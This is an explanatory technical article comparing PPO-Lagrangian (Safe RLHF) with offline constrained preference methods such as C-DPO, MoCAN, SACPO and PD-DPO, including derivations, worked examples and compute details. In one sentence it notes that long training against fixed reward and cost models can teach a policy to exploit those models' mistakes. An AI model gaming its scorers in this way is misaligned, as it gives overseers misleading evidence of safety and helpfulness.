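# Compute cost and training stability of PPO-Lagrangian and offline constrained preference optimization

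## What are PPO-Lagrangian and offline constrained preference optimization?

PPO-Lagrangian and offline constrained preference optimization are two ways to train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness under a fixed limit. Both start from a model that already follows instructions, and both learn from human judgements about pairs of responses. PPO-Lagrangian is an online method, so the model writes new responses throughout training. Other networks score these responses, and a weight on harmfulness rises or falls with the harm in recent ones. The offline methods instead train the model on a fixed set of response pairs, with a loss similar to the one used in ordinary classification.

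The standard example of the online approach is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), from a Peking University team. It added a limit on harm to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for tuning a chatbot on human preferences. The offline family descends from direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a way to do RLHF without reinforcement learning. Advocates of the offline methods say they can produce the same constrained model with less compute and more stable training. This is plausible because the two families share most of their mathematics.

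### The constrained problem

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some prompts. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. A single score for "good response" has to blend the two judgements, while a constraint keeps them separate.

Call the model in training the policy, π. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. Let r(x, y) be the reward, a score for helpfulness, and c(x, y) the cost, a score for harm. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before training. The problem is then

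maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b.

The averages run over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two diverge, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The cost threshold is b. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) write the problem in this form, with b set to zero, in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*.

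The constraint applies to an average. Dai and colleagues first wrote a stricter version, which required every response to every prompt to score at or below zero, then relaxed it because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that. The average can be zero even when many responses are harmful, if the others are safe enough to offset them. Dai and colleagues address this with the adjustable threshold, which they set at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two.

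### From preference pairs to scores

Nobody can write r or c down as a formula, but people can compare two responses. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that an annotator preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links such labels to hidden scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

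Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Training a reward model adjusts a network's scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible.

To train the cost model, annotators also judge which response in the same pair is more harmful. When Dai and colleagues asked about helpfulness and harmfulness separately, annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. The labels are still noisy, and the noise affects every method discussed here.

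A constraint such as "average cost below zero" is meaningless if the costs are Bradley-Terry scores, because those scores have no fixed zero. The model uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of its predictions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it hardly matters when the scores are used as a reward.

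To set the zero point, Dai and colleagues also have annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. An extra term in the cost model's loss then pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The first-round cost model trained with this term got 95.62% of the safety labels right, compared with 55.4% for a model trained without it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, instead require the policy to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin. This constraint uses only the difference between the two models' safety scores, so a constant shift in the scores cancels out.

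### The Lagrangian and its solution

The textbook treatment of a constraint is to turn it into a price. With the threshold at zero, the Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward the policy loses for each unit of cost. At λ = 0, the policy is not penalised for harm. At a very high λ, it gives up nearly all helpfulness for a little more safety. Huang and colleagues point out that maximising L solves the constrained problem only at the right λ.

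For any fixed λ, the best policy has a closed form:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x).

The partition function Z_λ(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Rewriting the Lagrangian in terms of π_λ gives

L(π, λ) = β·E[log Z_λ(x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term does not contain π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_λ. So the optimal policy is π_λ, which is the reference model reweighted to favor responses with high reward and low cost. The reweighting is stronger when β is small.

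At the optimum, the Lagrangian reduces to β·E[log Z_λ(x)]. This is the dual function, which gives the best achievable value of the Lagrangian at each λ, and the right multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes it. This works if at least one policy has an average cost strictly below the threshold, a requirement known as Slater's condition. Du and colleagues consider it reasonable in practice because a model that refuses harmful requests would meet it. A bigger worry is that the result covers all conceivable policies, while a real network can represent only some of them. Du and colleagues concede that the problem may then stop being convex.

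Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, differs from this formula only in that it adds the drift penalty to the cost as well as subtracting it from the reward. The penalty's weight relative to r − λc is therefore β(1 + λ) instead of β, so it pulls the policy harder towards the reference model as λ rises.

### A toy problem with two responses

An example small enough to solve by hand illustrates this. It has one prompt, a dangerous question, and two possible responses. Response A is a full answer with reward 2 and cost +1. Response B is a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1. The reference model gives each response probability one half, β is 1, and the threshold is 0.

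At multiplier λ, the closed form weights A by e^(2−λ) and B by e^λ, so A has probability σ(2 − 2λ). The expected cost is P(A) − P(B) = tanh(1 − λ), which is zero at λ = 1, so the right multiplier is 1.

| λ | Probability of A | Expected reward | Expected cost | Dual function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
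| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.76 | 1.43 |

The dual function here is 1 + log cosh(1 − λ). Its minimum, 1, equals the value of the constrained optimum, where the policy is identical to the reference model and earns an average reward of 1. The function's slope at any λ is minus the expected cost. This holds beyond this toy example, which is why measuring the average cost is enough to know which way to move λ, up if the cost is above the threshold and down if it is below.

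The toy example also shows that an average constraint can be weak. The policy at the solution satisfies the constraint exactly but still gives the dangerous answer, A, half the time. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 moves the correct multiplier to about 1.55 and reduces A to a quarter of responses.

### Why the formula allows two routes

With two possible responses, Z_λ(x) is a sum of two terms. But a language model can produce an enormous number of responses, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation. Knowing the formula for π_λ therefore doesn't by itself give us a network that behaves like it.

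PPO-Lagrangian searches for π_λ by trial and error. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses from the current policy and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, while limiting the size of each update. It requires scores for individual responses but not Z_λ(x). In the Lagrangian version, the score combines reward and cost at the current λ, and the algorithm then adjusts λ based on the average cost of recent samples. Training therefore moves the policy toward a π_λ that changes as λ does.

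The offline route turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y) = β·log(π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z_λ(x).

The troublesome last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses, so the term drops out, and the probability of a human preference now depends on nothing but the policy and the reference model. With λ = 0 this is DPO. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, its loss is

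−log σ(β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The policy learns directly from the labels, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

Du and colleagues point out that when λ > 0, the derivation requires preferences generated by r − λc, but annotators judged helpfulness and harm separately. In the toy problem, they would pick A as more helpful 88% of the time and as more harmful 88% of the time. At λ = 1 the two combined scores are equal, so A should be preferred 50% of the time, a rate that neither set of labels provides.

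The offline methods differ mainly in how they work around this. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) relabels the pairs for each λ, using trained reward and cost models. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) trains for reward first and safety second, which is possible because the exponential in the closed form splits into two factors. Du and colleagues rearrange the loss so that the harm labels can train the policy directly. Some of these methods still need a reward model and a cost model, so working offline does not always remove the extra networks.

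### The shared test bed

Much of the evidence on both methods comes from one family of data and models from the Peking University group. The dataset is PKU-SafeRLHF. Its large version (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024, *PKU-SafeRLHF*) contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels in 19 categories of harm, and 166,800 preference comparisons, including separate ones for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models wrote most of the prompts, and annotators worked with an AI system on the labels.

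However, the name PKU-SafeRLHF covers several releases, so two papers that report results on it may have trained on different data. The project page, PKU-Beaver's *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, announced a first release of 10,000 instances, while Huang and colleagues use one with about 27,000 training and 3,000 test entries.

The usual starting model is the group's reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of the 2023 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset. (Du and colleagues describe it as a Llama-2 derivative, which conflicts with the account in Safe RLHF.) Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, so a constraint has something to change. Human annotators judged 53.08% of its responses to the team's evaluation prompts to be harmful.

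Three successive rounds of Safe RLHF produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round used new human labels, new reward and cost models, and another run of PPO-Lagrangian. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model. The share of harmful responses fell to 2.45% by Beaver-v3. The reference model also changed, so in round two the drift penalty tied the policy to Beaver-v1 instead of Alpaca-7B.

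This matters whenever an offline method is compared with "Safe RLHF". Huang and colleagues compare their method with Beaver-v1, which was trained for one round, while Du and colleagues compare theirs with Beaver-v3, which was trained on three rounds of fresh data. Beaver-v3 is a much stronger baseline, and some of its lead may come from the data rather than from PPO.

### What "cost" and "stability" mean

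The "cost" in the constraint is the harm score c, which is separate from compute cost. A method's compute cost is the number of models it holds in memory, the hardware it needs and the GPU hours it takes. One GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, and hours on different chips are not equivalent.

"Stability" has a looser meaning. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and describe their own method, DPO, as stable, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits DPO with better training stability. Huang and colleagues make the same complaint about Lagrangian methods in their introduction, with a citation. None of these remarks defines stability in terms of a quantity that one could check. Huang and colleagues also use "stability" to describe a different result, a proof that small errors in the reward and safety models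 do only limited damage to the final policy.

In a stable training run, the multiplier settles rather than continuing to swing, and reward and text quality do not collapse partway through. A second run with another random seed or slightly different settings also produces much the same model.

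## What happens in one PPO-Lagrangian training step?

In one step of PPO-Lagrangian, the policy answers a batch of prompts, other networks score the answers, and the algorithm then updates the policy, two critics and the multiplier λ. The version that Dai and colleagues describe uses six networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, the cost model, a reward critic and a cost critic.

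*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software framework for RLHF, divides the work of these networks into generation, inference and training. In generation, the policy produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a forward pass through the whole network for each token. In inference, a network processes a finished response in a single forward pass. Training adds a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights.

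Training a network takes more GPU memory than running inference with it, because the GPU must store gradients and the optimizer's running statistics for every weight, in addition to the weights themselves.

| Part of the step | Network | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Write responses | Policy | Generation |
| Score helpfulness | Reward model | One forward pass |
| Score harm | Cost model | One forward pass |
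| Measure drift | Reference model | One forward pass |
| Predict future reward and cost | Both critics | One forward pass each |
| Improve the policy on the scores | Policy | Gradient update |
| Imitate stored answers (PTX) | Policy | Gradient update |
| Improve the predictions | Both critics | Gradient update each |
| Adjust λ | None | Arithmetic on one number |

### Writing the responses

The prompts come from a pool that mixes ordinary questions with safety-related ones. In the Safe RLHF runs, the policy generated two responses of up to 512 tokens for each prompt. Dai and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 1.2, which somewhat raises the policy's probabilities for unlikely tokens and so gives more varied responses.

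Generating responses is usually the slowest part of the step. A GPU works efficiently when it extends many responses at once, but short responses finish early and leave it with a few long ones. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) reports a test in which one copy of a model produced 1,453 tokens per second while extending 24 responses, and another produced only 103 per second with one response left. It also reports that the median response in a million real chatbot conversations was 378 tokens long, while one in twenty was longer than about 1,370. Safe RLHF limits responses to 512 tokens, which cuts off most of this long tail.

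Wang and colleagues put generation at more than 68.4% of total RLHF time. Sheng and colleagues report a lower share on their own system, where generation and the policy's gradient updates together took 58.9%. They found that generation alone took up to 81.2% on a competing system that did not cache intermediate results between tokens. So the share depends heavily on the software. These figures come from ordinary RLHF with four networks. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second critic but no extra generation, so generation should take a somewhat smaller share of its time.

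The other networks can't process a response until the policy has generated it. According to *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), mainstream frameworks still run generation, scoring and training in turn on a shared pool of GPUs, so a few slow responses can delay the whole step.

### Scoring the responses

Dai and colleagues built the reward model and the cost model from language models by replacing each one's last layer with a layer that outputs a single score. The algorithm assigns each model's score to the final token, at position T, and zero to every earlier token.

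The drift penalty, by contrast, applies to every token. Write a_t for the token at position t and s_t for the prompt plus everything before that token. The reference model supplies the probability that it would have given to a_t, and the algorithm computes

k_t = −log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)).

This is negative when the policy likes the token more than the reference model does. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the sum of k_t over a response is minus the KL divergence. The final per-token signals are

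r̂_t = r_t + β·k_t and ĉ_t = c_t − β·k_t,

where r_t and c_t are zero except at the last token.

Suppose a three-token response has reward 2 and cost 1, β is 0.1, and k_t is −0.5, 0 and 0.2 for the three tokens. The last two columns show (r̂_t − λĉ_t)/(1 + λ), the combination the policy update uses.

| Token | r̂_t | ĉ_t | Combined, λ = 1 | Combined, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
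| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 0.98 | 0.52 | −0.23 |

At λ = 1 the algorithm treats the response as good on balance, and as bad at λ = 3. The drift penalty on the first token stays at −0.05 in both cases, because dividing by 1 + λ cancels the extra penalty from counting drift in both signals.

The Safe RLHF preprint uses a different formula. Dai and colleagues gave each signal half the penalty, β/2, citing the later division by 1 + λ. By the arithmetic above, this makes the penalty half as strong as in the conference version. Both versions list β = 0.1 for the same three models, so at most one of the formulas can describe the actual runs.

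### Two critics and two sets of advantages

Because a score is placed on the last token, the critics help estimate how much each of the several hundred tokens in a response contributed to it. Given a partly written response, the reward critic predicts how much r̂ is still to come, and the cost critic does the same for ĉ. Each critic makes its predictions for every position in one forward pass.

The algorithm turns these predictions into advantages, which estimate how much better or worse each token made things than the critic expected. Leaving out discounting, the surprise at token t is

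δ_t = r̂_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where V is the reward critic's prediction and is zero once the response has ended. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the standard method, adds up the surprises from token t onwards, with weights that shrink for later tokens. The same calculation with ĉ_t and the cost critic gives the cost advantages. Call the two results A^r_t and A^c_t.

Two critics make sense because λ keeps changing, and a single critic for r̂ − λĉ would have to relearn its predictions each time. Separate critics predict quantities that don't contain λ. A run script copyrighted by PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group's software organisation, starts each critic by default as a copy of the matching reward or cost model.

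After scoring, both critics get a gradient update. Dai and colleagues give formulas for the policy's losses but not for the critics'. The usual choice in PPO is the squared error between the critic's prediction and the total reward or cost that followed.

Not every implementation includes the second critic. Sheng and colleagues' sample code for Safe RLHF adds a cost model to ordinary PPO but calls only one critic, so their speed measurements for "Safe-RLHF" may leave out some of the computation that the original algorithm requires.

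### The policy update

PPO compares the policy in training with π_old, the policy before the update, through the ratio

ρ_t = π(a_t|s_t)/π_old(a_t|s_t).

The reward loss is

L_R = −E[min(ρ_t·A^r_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A^r_t)],

where clip holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.1, raising the probability of a good token lowers the loss until the token is 10% more likely than before, and then the incentive stops. The cost loss L_C has the same form with A^c_t. Dai and colleagues combine them as

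L = (L_R − λ·L_C)/(1 + λ).

Lowering the loss L raises reward and lowers cost. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add up to one. At λ = 1, reward and cost each get half the weight, and at λ = 4, reward gets a fifth and cost gets four fifths. Without the division, a large λ would also make the step larger.

The cost term as printed has a flaw. L_C enters with a minus sign, so the minimum inside it limits changes in the wrong direction. If a token proves more harmful than expected, the loss keeps falling as the token becomes less likely, with no stop at 1 − ε, and the limit takes effect only if the token has become more likely. Taking the maximum in L_C or combining the two advantages before clipping would fix this. The flaw may have had little effect in practice. The ratio equals 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping matters only when the policy takes several updates from the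 same responses, and the PKU-Alignment script makes just one pass by default.

The policy also trains on stored text through what Dai and colleagues call the PTX loss, after "pretraining". Ordinary RLHF recipes use it to stop the model from losing its general language ability. LLaMA's pretraining data was not available to the team, so they used the Alpaca instruction dataset, on which the starting model had already trained:

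L_PTX = −E[log π(y|x)], averaged over stored prompts x and answers y.

This is plain supervised learning. It takes a forward and a backward pass but no generation, no scores and no critic. The full update at step k, for policy weights θ, learning rate η and PTX weight γ, is

θ_(k+1) = θ_k − η/(1 + λ_k)·∇[L_R − λ_k·L_C] − η·γ·∇L_PTX.

The PTX term, which trains the model on the stored answers, is not divided by 1 + λ. The reward and cost terms are, so their weights always add up to one and a rising λ does not make them outweigh the PTX term.

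### The multiplier update

The last thing to change is λ. Define J_C as the policy's average cost minus the threshold b (Dai and colleagues write it as the average cost plus a constant d, with d = −b). It is positive when the policy is too harmful. The update is

ln λ_(k+1) = ln λ_k + α·λ_k·J_C,

where α is the multiplier's own learning rate. Taking exponentials gives λ_(k+1) = λ_k·exp(α·λ_k·J_C). This is gradient ascent on the penalty λ·J_C, taken with respect to ln λ, which is where the extra factor of λ_k comes from.

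Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive automatically. The textbook rule, λ_(k+1) = max(0, λ_k + α·J_C), needs an explicit floor at zero, and λ can stay at zero. The logarithmic rule also makes λ change faster when it is large. For small steps, the change is about α·λ²·J_C. With α = 0.01 and an average cost 2 points above the threshold, one update takes λ from 1 to 1.02, but from 4 to 4.33. The textbook rule would add 0.02 in both cases.

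J_C is an average over every prompt and every response the policy might write, so it can't be measured exactly. Dai and colleagues estimate it with a moving average of recent cost-model outputs. The PKU-Alignment script sets the window to 128 costs and also caps λ at 5, a limit that the published formula lacks. Averaging reduces the noise from any single batch, but some of the costs may come from responses that earlier versions of the policy wrote, so λ can respond late to a change. The average uses the raw scores c, without the drift penalty, so drifting away from the reference model does not by itself count as a violation.

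Updating λ doesn't require a separate network, because the cost model has already scored the responses. Implementations can update λ at different times. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a safe reinforcement learning library, describes updating it after all rounds of policy updates are complete.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

A training run repeats these steps. The first round's training curve covers about 300 steps, and the reward and cost models stay fixed throughout. The policy moves towards kinds of response that those models may never have been trained on, which is one reason each of the three rounds uses fresh labels and new models.

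For each round, the latest model generates three to six different responses to each prompt, sampled at several temperatures from almost zero to 1.2. Comparing every pair gives 3 to 15 comparisons per prompt. Crowdworkers take about two weeks to label the data, and professional quality control takes another week. The new reward and cost models start from the original LLaMA-7B.

Dai and colleagues give the composition of the data in each round:

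| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Prompts from researchers' attacks | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs with two safe responses | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Pairs with one safe response | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Pairs with two unsafe responses | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
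| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

Pairs with two unsafe responses fell from 44% of the data to 6%, so a fixed dataset from round one would poorly represent the round-three policy's responses.

The cost model's accuracy also fell by about ten points after the first round, possibly because the remaining harmful responses were harder to recognise, such as a refusal that goes on to give dangerous details. Training adjusts λ using the cost model's scores rather than human judgement, so the constraint is only as reliable as those scores.

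At the end of a run, the researchers choose among policies saved at different steps rather than automatically keeping the final one, because training for too long against fixed reward and cost models can teach the policy to exploit those models' mistakes. They compare the saved policies using human ratings on a small test set and scores from reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. They use the same selection procedure for the other reinforcement learning methods in their experiments.

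## How do the offline methods train under a constraint?

Almost every offline method ends by training with a DPO-style loss on stored pairs. These methods apply the constraint by changing either the labels on those pairs or the reference model. Relabeling requires a way to score both helpfulness and harm, while changing the reference requires a policy that has already learned to be helpful. Throughout this section, λ is a given positive number.

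### Ranking pairs by a combined score

C-DPO, the method in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, computes preference labels that annotators didn't provide. Before training, a reward model and a cost model score both responses in every stored pair, giving each response a reward r and a cost c. For a given λ, C-DPO labels the response with the higher r − λc as preferred, then runs ordinary DPO on these labels with the usual reference model and β.

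In this scheme, λ affects training only by determining which response in each pair is preferred. If one response scores 2 points higher on reward but 4 points higher on cost, it is preferred when λ is below 0.5 and rejected when λ is above 0.5. A response that is both more helpful and safer is preferred at every λ. The scores don't depend on λ, so trying a new value requires relabeling the pairs but not rescoring the responses.

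The C-DPO paper proves that DPO reaches the right policy if there are enough labels and each is drawn at random, with response y₁ preferred to y₂ with probability σ(r_λ(x, y₁) − r_λ(x, y₂)), where r_λ = r − λc. To save computation, the implementation skips the random draws and always prefers the response with the higher r_λ.

In the toy problem from the first section, at λ = 0.5, the dangerous answer A has a combined score of 1.5 and the refusal B has 0.5. With random draws, A would win 73% of the time, and DPO would settle on a policy that gives A 73% of the time, which is the correct π_λ. With ranking, A wins every time, so the loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely, and there is no optimum short of 100%. At λ = 1.5 the same happens with B. The constrained solution is a 50% mixture, which ranking can't produce at any λ, except perhaps by accident at the exact tie.

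The problem is less severe on a real dataset, because different pairs swap labels at different values of λ and a network that sees each pair only a few times stops well short of certainty. But how far the policy drifts then depends on the length of training as well as on β, so the formula for π_λ no longer predicts the final policy. C-DPO therefore has to measure the policy's cost after each DPO run. The new policy generates responses, the cost model scores them, and C-DPO updates λ and relabels the pairs for the next run. It returns the policy with the highest reward among those that met the cost threshold.

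C-DPO needs three trained models before it can start: a reference model, a reward model and a cost model. The researchers made the reference model by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on all of BeaverTails, an earlier preference dataset from the Peking University group. They used existing reward and cost models, also trained on the full dataset, and then ran C-DPO on 15,000 randomly chosen entries from it. They concede that relying on the reward and cost models gives up one of DPO's main advantages.

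### Drawing the labels at random

MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization) uses the same components in a different order. Huang and colleagues first fix λ using scored responses from the reference model, then train the policy in a single DPO run. Their safety score g is the cost c with its sign flipped, so their combined score r + λg equals r − λc.

MoCAN labels each pair randomly, using the two combined scores to compute a Bradley-Terry probability and drawing from it to decide which response counts as preferred. Huang and colleagues call these labels pseudo-preferences. When the scores differ by one point, the lower-scoring response gets the preferred label 27% of the time.

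The noise this adds is useful because DPO uses how often the better response wins to estimate how much better it is, and ranking discards that information. A single draw reveals little, so the method relies on training on many similar pairs. Huang and colleagues state that the final policy approximates the constrained optimum if the pseudo-preference dataset is large enough and the network can represent every policy, though no real network meets the second condition.

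The two responses in a pair can be sampled from the reference model or taken from an existing dataset. The safety threshold affects the policy only through the value of λ. It shifts every combined score by the same amount, so it cancels when the method compares two responses and doesn't appear in the DPO run.

Huang and colleagues describe their approach as "one-shot", which is accurate for a single threshold. A different threshold needs a different λ and another DPO run, although the scored responses can be reused. In their experiments, they chose eight safety margins and fine-tuned the reference model with the corresponding values of λ. Du and colleagues mention a 2025 successor, CAID, which extends the scheme to several rounds.

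### Using trained policies as scores

MoCAN requires a trained reward model and a trained safety model. PeCAN, the preference-based variant, is for cases where only the annotated pairs are available. It first runs DPO twice from the same reference model, once on the helpfulness labels to produce a policy π_r and once on the safety labels to produce π_g.

By the rearranged closed form behind DPO, β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals r up to a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, and π_g yields g in the same way. PeCAN drops those terms and uses

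s_λ(x, y) = β·[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ·log(π_g(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The difference in s_λ between two responses equals their difference in r + λg, so PeCAN can use s_λ to draw pseudo-preferences for the stored pairs. A third DPO run trains the final policy on these pseudo-preferences.

Dropping those terms rules out an absolute threshold on cost, so PeCAN uses Huang and colleagues' margin constraint instead. It estimates the quantities this constraint requires from the probabilities that π_ref and π_g assign to sampled responses.

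The substitution is exact only if both early DPO runs reach their optimum. Huang and colleagues found that PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, and they attribute this to imperfect early runs, whose probabilities measured helpfulness and safety inaccurately. Errors in either early policy carry over into the labels for the third. The method also needs another policy for each added safety property.

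### Training for helpfulness, then safety

SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, also trains first for helpfulness, but it then trains for safety on top of the result, so two runs are enough. The justification is one line of algebra. The closed form contains exp((r + λg)/β), which equals exp(r/β)·exp(λg/β). Up to a constant for each prompt, the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β) is just π_r, the policy trained for helpfulness alone. So

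π_λ(y|x) = π_r(y|x)·exp(λ·g(x, y)/β) / Y(x),

where Y(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

This has the same shape as the solution of an ordinary, unconstrained problem in which the score is g, the reference model is π_r and the strength of the drift penalty is β/λ. DPO can solve that problem directly from the safety labels. Write y_s for the safer response in a pair and y_h for the more harmful one. The second-stage loss is

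−log σ((β/λ)·log(π(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)) − (β/λ)·log(π(y_h|x)/π_r(y_h|x))).

Training uses the annotators' original labels, without relabeling them or combining them into one score. λ appears only in the ratio β/λ, so a larger λ weakens the penalty for moving away from the helpful policy and lets the safety labels change the model more. The SACPO model that Du and colleagues evaluated used β = 0.1 and β/λ = 0.025, so λ was 4.

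In the toy problem, the first stage produces a policy that picks the dangerous answer A 88% of the time. The safety labels also mark A as the more harmful response 88% of the time. At λ = 1 the second stage exactly undoes the first, and the policy picks A 50% of the time, which is the constrained solution. At λ = 2 it picks A 12% of the time. Both figures match the table in the first section.

The algebra works in either order, so safety could also come first, and the paper reports comparable models both ways. The algebra requires the penalty to be a KL divergence, because with other measures of drift the solution no longer splits into two factors.

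Splitting the training into two stages also means that the helpfulness and safety datasets don't have to share prompts. The stages can use different algorithms too, though not every combination worked well when the researchers tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety worked well, but DPO for helpfulness followed by KTO for safety did significantly worse than DPO for both. The researchers guess that KTO is a poor fit for safety training but don't establish why.

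Another advantage, according to the paper, is that developers can start with an open model that somebody else has already tuned for helpfulness and run only the safety stage. This seems fair, but the safety stage preserves that model's existing preferences, which may differ from the helpfulness the developer would have trained for.

### Averaging two sets of weights

With SACPO, every new value of λ means another safety run. P-SACPO needs only one. It runs the second stage with a multiplier λ̄ that is deliberately too large, producing an over-cautious model, and then mixes that model with the helpful one:

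θ = q·θ_safe + (1 − q)·θ_helpful.

Here θ stands for all of a network's weights and q is between 0 and 1. The method averages the networks weight by weight, without further training. In the experiments β/λ̄ was 0.01, so with β = 0.1 the large multiplier λ̄ was 10. The researchers tried q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

Averaging the two models' weights might work because averaging their log-probabilities would, if both models are optimal. In that case, log π_helpful is log π_ref + r/β and log π_safe is log π_ref + (r + λ̄g)/β, apart from terms that are the same for every response. Averaging them with a fraction q on log π_safe gives log π_ref + (r + qλ̄g)/β, which is the log-probability under the optimal policy for the multiplier qλ̄. For example, an equal mixture of λ = 0 and λ = 10 would give λ = 5.

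However, P-SACPO averages weights, and a network's log-probabilities are not a linear function of its weights, so a merged model with q = 0.5 may behave quite differently from one trained at λ = 5. The paper relies on earlier findings that simple averaging works well for models derived from the same base, as these are. Du and colleagues note that the method has no theoretical guarantee. P-SACPO is attractive in practice because a developer can produce and test a model with another q without another training run.

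### Fitting the policy to the harm labels

Du and colleagues' method, PD-DPO (primal-dual DPO), starts from the harm labels. Its central idea is that if the optimal policy determines the cost, the policy can be trained on harm labels. The derivation has three steps.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators judge y_h more harmful than y_s with probability σ(c(x, y_h) − c(x, y_s)). Solving the closed form for the cost gives

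c(x, y) = (1/λ)·[r(x, y) − β·log(π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β·log Z_λ(x)].

Substituting this into the probability removes Z_λ, because it is the same for both responses. The resulting expression contains the policy, the reference model and the unknown reward r.

The last step removes the reward. A first DPO run on the helpfulness labels produces π_r, and β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals r up to another term that cancels. So the difference in reward between two responses can be read off from the probabilities that π_r and π_ref give them, and a separate reward model is unnecessary. To write the loss, define

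u(y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The first part is the reward that the helpful policy implies, and the second is the combined score r − λc that the policy in training implies. Their difference is the implied λc. PD-DPO minimises

−log σ((1/λ)·[u(y_h) − u(y_s)])

over the pairs with harm labels.

π_ref appears in both logarithms in u and cancels, leaving u(y) = −β·log(π(y|x)/π_r(y|x)). Substituting this into the loss gives exactly the second-stage DPO loss of SACPO. The two methods therefore have the same objective for a fixed λ, although one paper derives it by splitting the closed form and the other by rearranging it.

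Du and colleagues report better results for PD-DPO than for SACPO. At least at λ = 4, where both methods have β/λ = 0.025, the gap must come from how they were run, not from the loss. The learning rates differ slightly (3e-5 for PD-DPO and 2e-5 for SACPO), and each team trained its own helpful policy. The second stage may also start from different models. Du and colleagues say they fine-tune the original reference model, while SACPO "realigns" the helpful policy, which suggests that training continues from that policy's weights.

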